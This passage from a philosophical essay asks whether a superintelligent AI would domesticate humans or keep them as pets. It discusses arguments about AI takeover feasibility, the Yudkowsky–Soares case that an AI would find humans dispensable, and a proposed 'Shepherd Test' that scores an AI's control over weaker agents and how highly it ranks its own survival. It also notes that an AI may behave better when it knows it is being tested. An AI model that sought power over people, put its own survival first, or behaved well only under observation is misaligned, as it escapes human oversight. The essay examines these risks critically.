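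The shaped version is the hardest for the abolitionist to answer. If it is wrong to create beings who will always be dependent and compliant, as the people of Calder now are, then it seems they should have no more children. Almost nobody would accept this. The natural remedy is to let them choose their own partners and help them manage more for themselves, so that their descendants recover what the Steward bred out. An abolitionist who prefers that remedy for people needs to explain why dogs or hardy sheep should not have the same chance. He might say that nobody could ever make a dog independent enough, but that is a claim about dogs' abilities that breeders could test.

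### Whether intelligence brings that much power

This matters only if an AI someday has the Steward's power. People often argue that one might by comparing humans to gorillas, whose survival depends on what humans do because humans are cleverer. Brock (2026), in *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument*, objects that this comparison gives listeners a picture of helplessness and skips the reasoning. Anyone who makes it should say which of the gorilla's weaknesses people would share, what the machine could do, and how that would give it power over people who opposed it.

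In a review of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis similarly questions the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. The review is quoted in *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading group on the book.

In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (2026), the engineer George Hotz, who blogs as geohot, argues on practical grounds that "You cannot take over the world with tokens", the pieces of text that a language model produces. His company makes a device about as complex as a mobile phone, and he finds that the hard part is dealing with suppliers who send the wrong component, or with parts that fail after twenty minutes. He adds that a chip takes three months to make, however clever its designer is.

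These are good reasons to expect a takeover to be slow, but weaker reasons to think it impossible. geohot himself expects machines, or some mixture of machines and humans, to succeed humanity in the long run. The history of dogs is also mixed evidence. Intelligence alone did not give people power over dogs, and a clever person alone with a pack of wolves would be in trouble. People gained that power because they were numerous, cooperated, and controlled dogs' food and breeding for thousands of years. But an AI that could run in millions of copies would also have numbers and cooperation.

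The Mercatus Center essay argues that people are much more likely to become domesticated than extinct, because AI will become something they depend on, like roads. Many people object to the motorways that cut through their cities, but too many others rely on them for anyone to remove them easily. This explains how a machine could become hard to get rid of without winning a fight, which is part of what Brock asks for.

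However, it does not explain how the machine would become a keeper. On Pettit's theory, roads cannot dominate anyone because they have no wishes, although the people who own or plan them can. If AI turns out like the road network, people will depend on it without having a master, and the debate over pets will be a poor guide to what is wrong with that dependence. The debate will be a better guide if the AI has aims of its own and can act on them against people's wishes.

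### Would it want to keep people as they are?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think it is too optimistic to expect a superintelligence to keep people as pets. They do not expect it to have much use for people. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, on the book's website, they point out that a human and an AI playing chess together beat a human alone but lose to an AI alone.

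In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, another page on the site, they imagine an AI that loves symmetry. Someone might hope that it would keep people because human bodies are symmetrical. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in stages:

1. The AI could rearrange the atoms in a human body into something more symmetrical.
2. Even if it did want humans, those alive today are not the most symmetrical possible. It would do better to clone the best one or engineer new ones.
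3. Even if it wanted today's humans, letting them run around is not the cheapest way to keep them. It would probably store them somewhere small.

Farmers wanted eggs and meat from chickens, so they put hens in cages and bred birds with breasts so large that some cannot walk. Some companies are trying to make beef without cows, and if they succeed there will be far fewer cows. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people will live well under a superintelligence only if it cares at least a little about the people themselves, and not just about something they provide.

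This argument is persuasive about usefulness, and it also applies to a wish for company. People who liked having wolves around bred them into dogs, and later bred some of those dogs into pugs. A superintelligence that kept humans because it found them charming would have a reason to make them more charming, which leads to the shaping version of Calder. Only an AI that valued people's own wishes would have a reason to leave them as they are.

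In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, his reply to the book, the economist Robin Hanson summarizes another part of its argument, that you can predict little about what a mind will want in new circumstances from knowing how evolution or training produced it. For example, it would have been very hard to predict that people would like ice cream. If that is right, nobody should be confident that a superintelligence would want pets, though nobody can rule it out. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that very few of the things it might want would require people.

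Others think an AI that cared about people even slightly might spare them, because it would give up so little by doing so. A commenter on the LessWrong post *But why would the AI kill us?* guesses that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by only about a billionth or a trillionth, and that keeping the Earth habitable would delay it by closer to a month than a year. A billionth of a $50,000 income is a two-hundredth of a cent. The commenter still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%.

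An AI that cared so little would not necessarily let people govern themselves, though. Leaving them alone on one planet might use few of its resources, but if it let them overrule it, they could block anything it wanted. Keeping people alive would probably require far less concern for them than keeping them free.

### The Shepherd Test

It would help to know how an AI treats weaker beings before it has power over people. Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025), in *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, propose the Shepherd Test. A shepherd looks after the flock but also kills some of the sheep. To pass, an AI must care for a less intelligent agent, control it, use it for the AI's own ends, and give a moral justification for all this.

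They also state the test as a formula. The AI gets separate scores from 0 to 1 for how much it uses the weaker agents, how far it controls them, how much care it gives them without direct benefit to itself, and how highly it ranks its own survival. There is no score for moral justification. The AI passes if every score reaches its threshold. The thresholds for use, control and survival are far above 0.5, and the one for care lies between two unspecified limits.

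Bouneffouf and colleagues write that an AI which passed their test would see the danger of "domesticating" humans and avoid it, but their formula favours domestication. A Steward that people could overrule would fail because it would not control them enough. Joan would fail too, since she hardly uses Alfie for anything. A farmer who was fond of his pigs, managed every hour of their lives and then sent them to slaughter could pass easily if he also looked after himself.

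The test makes more sense as an alarm. Bouneffouf and colleagues themselves call the ability it measures a potentially dangerous threshold, so a pass could be a reason to keep an AI away from power. The experiment they suggest would be useful even without the formula. A household robot shares a home with a simple cleaning robot, a toy robot that keeps breaking down and a simulated pet that needs recharging. The household robot earns rewards only for how well the household runs, and nobody tells it how to treat the others. Researchers could watch whether it lets the pet reach the charger when that wastes electricity. An AI that realised it was in a test might behave better than it would elsewhere, so bad treatment of the pet would be stronger evidence than good treatment.
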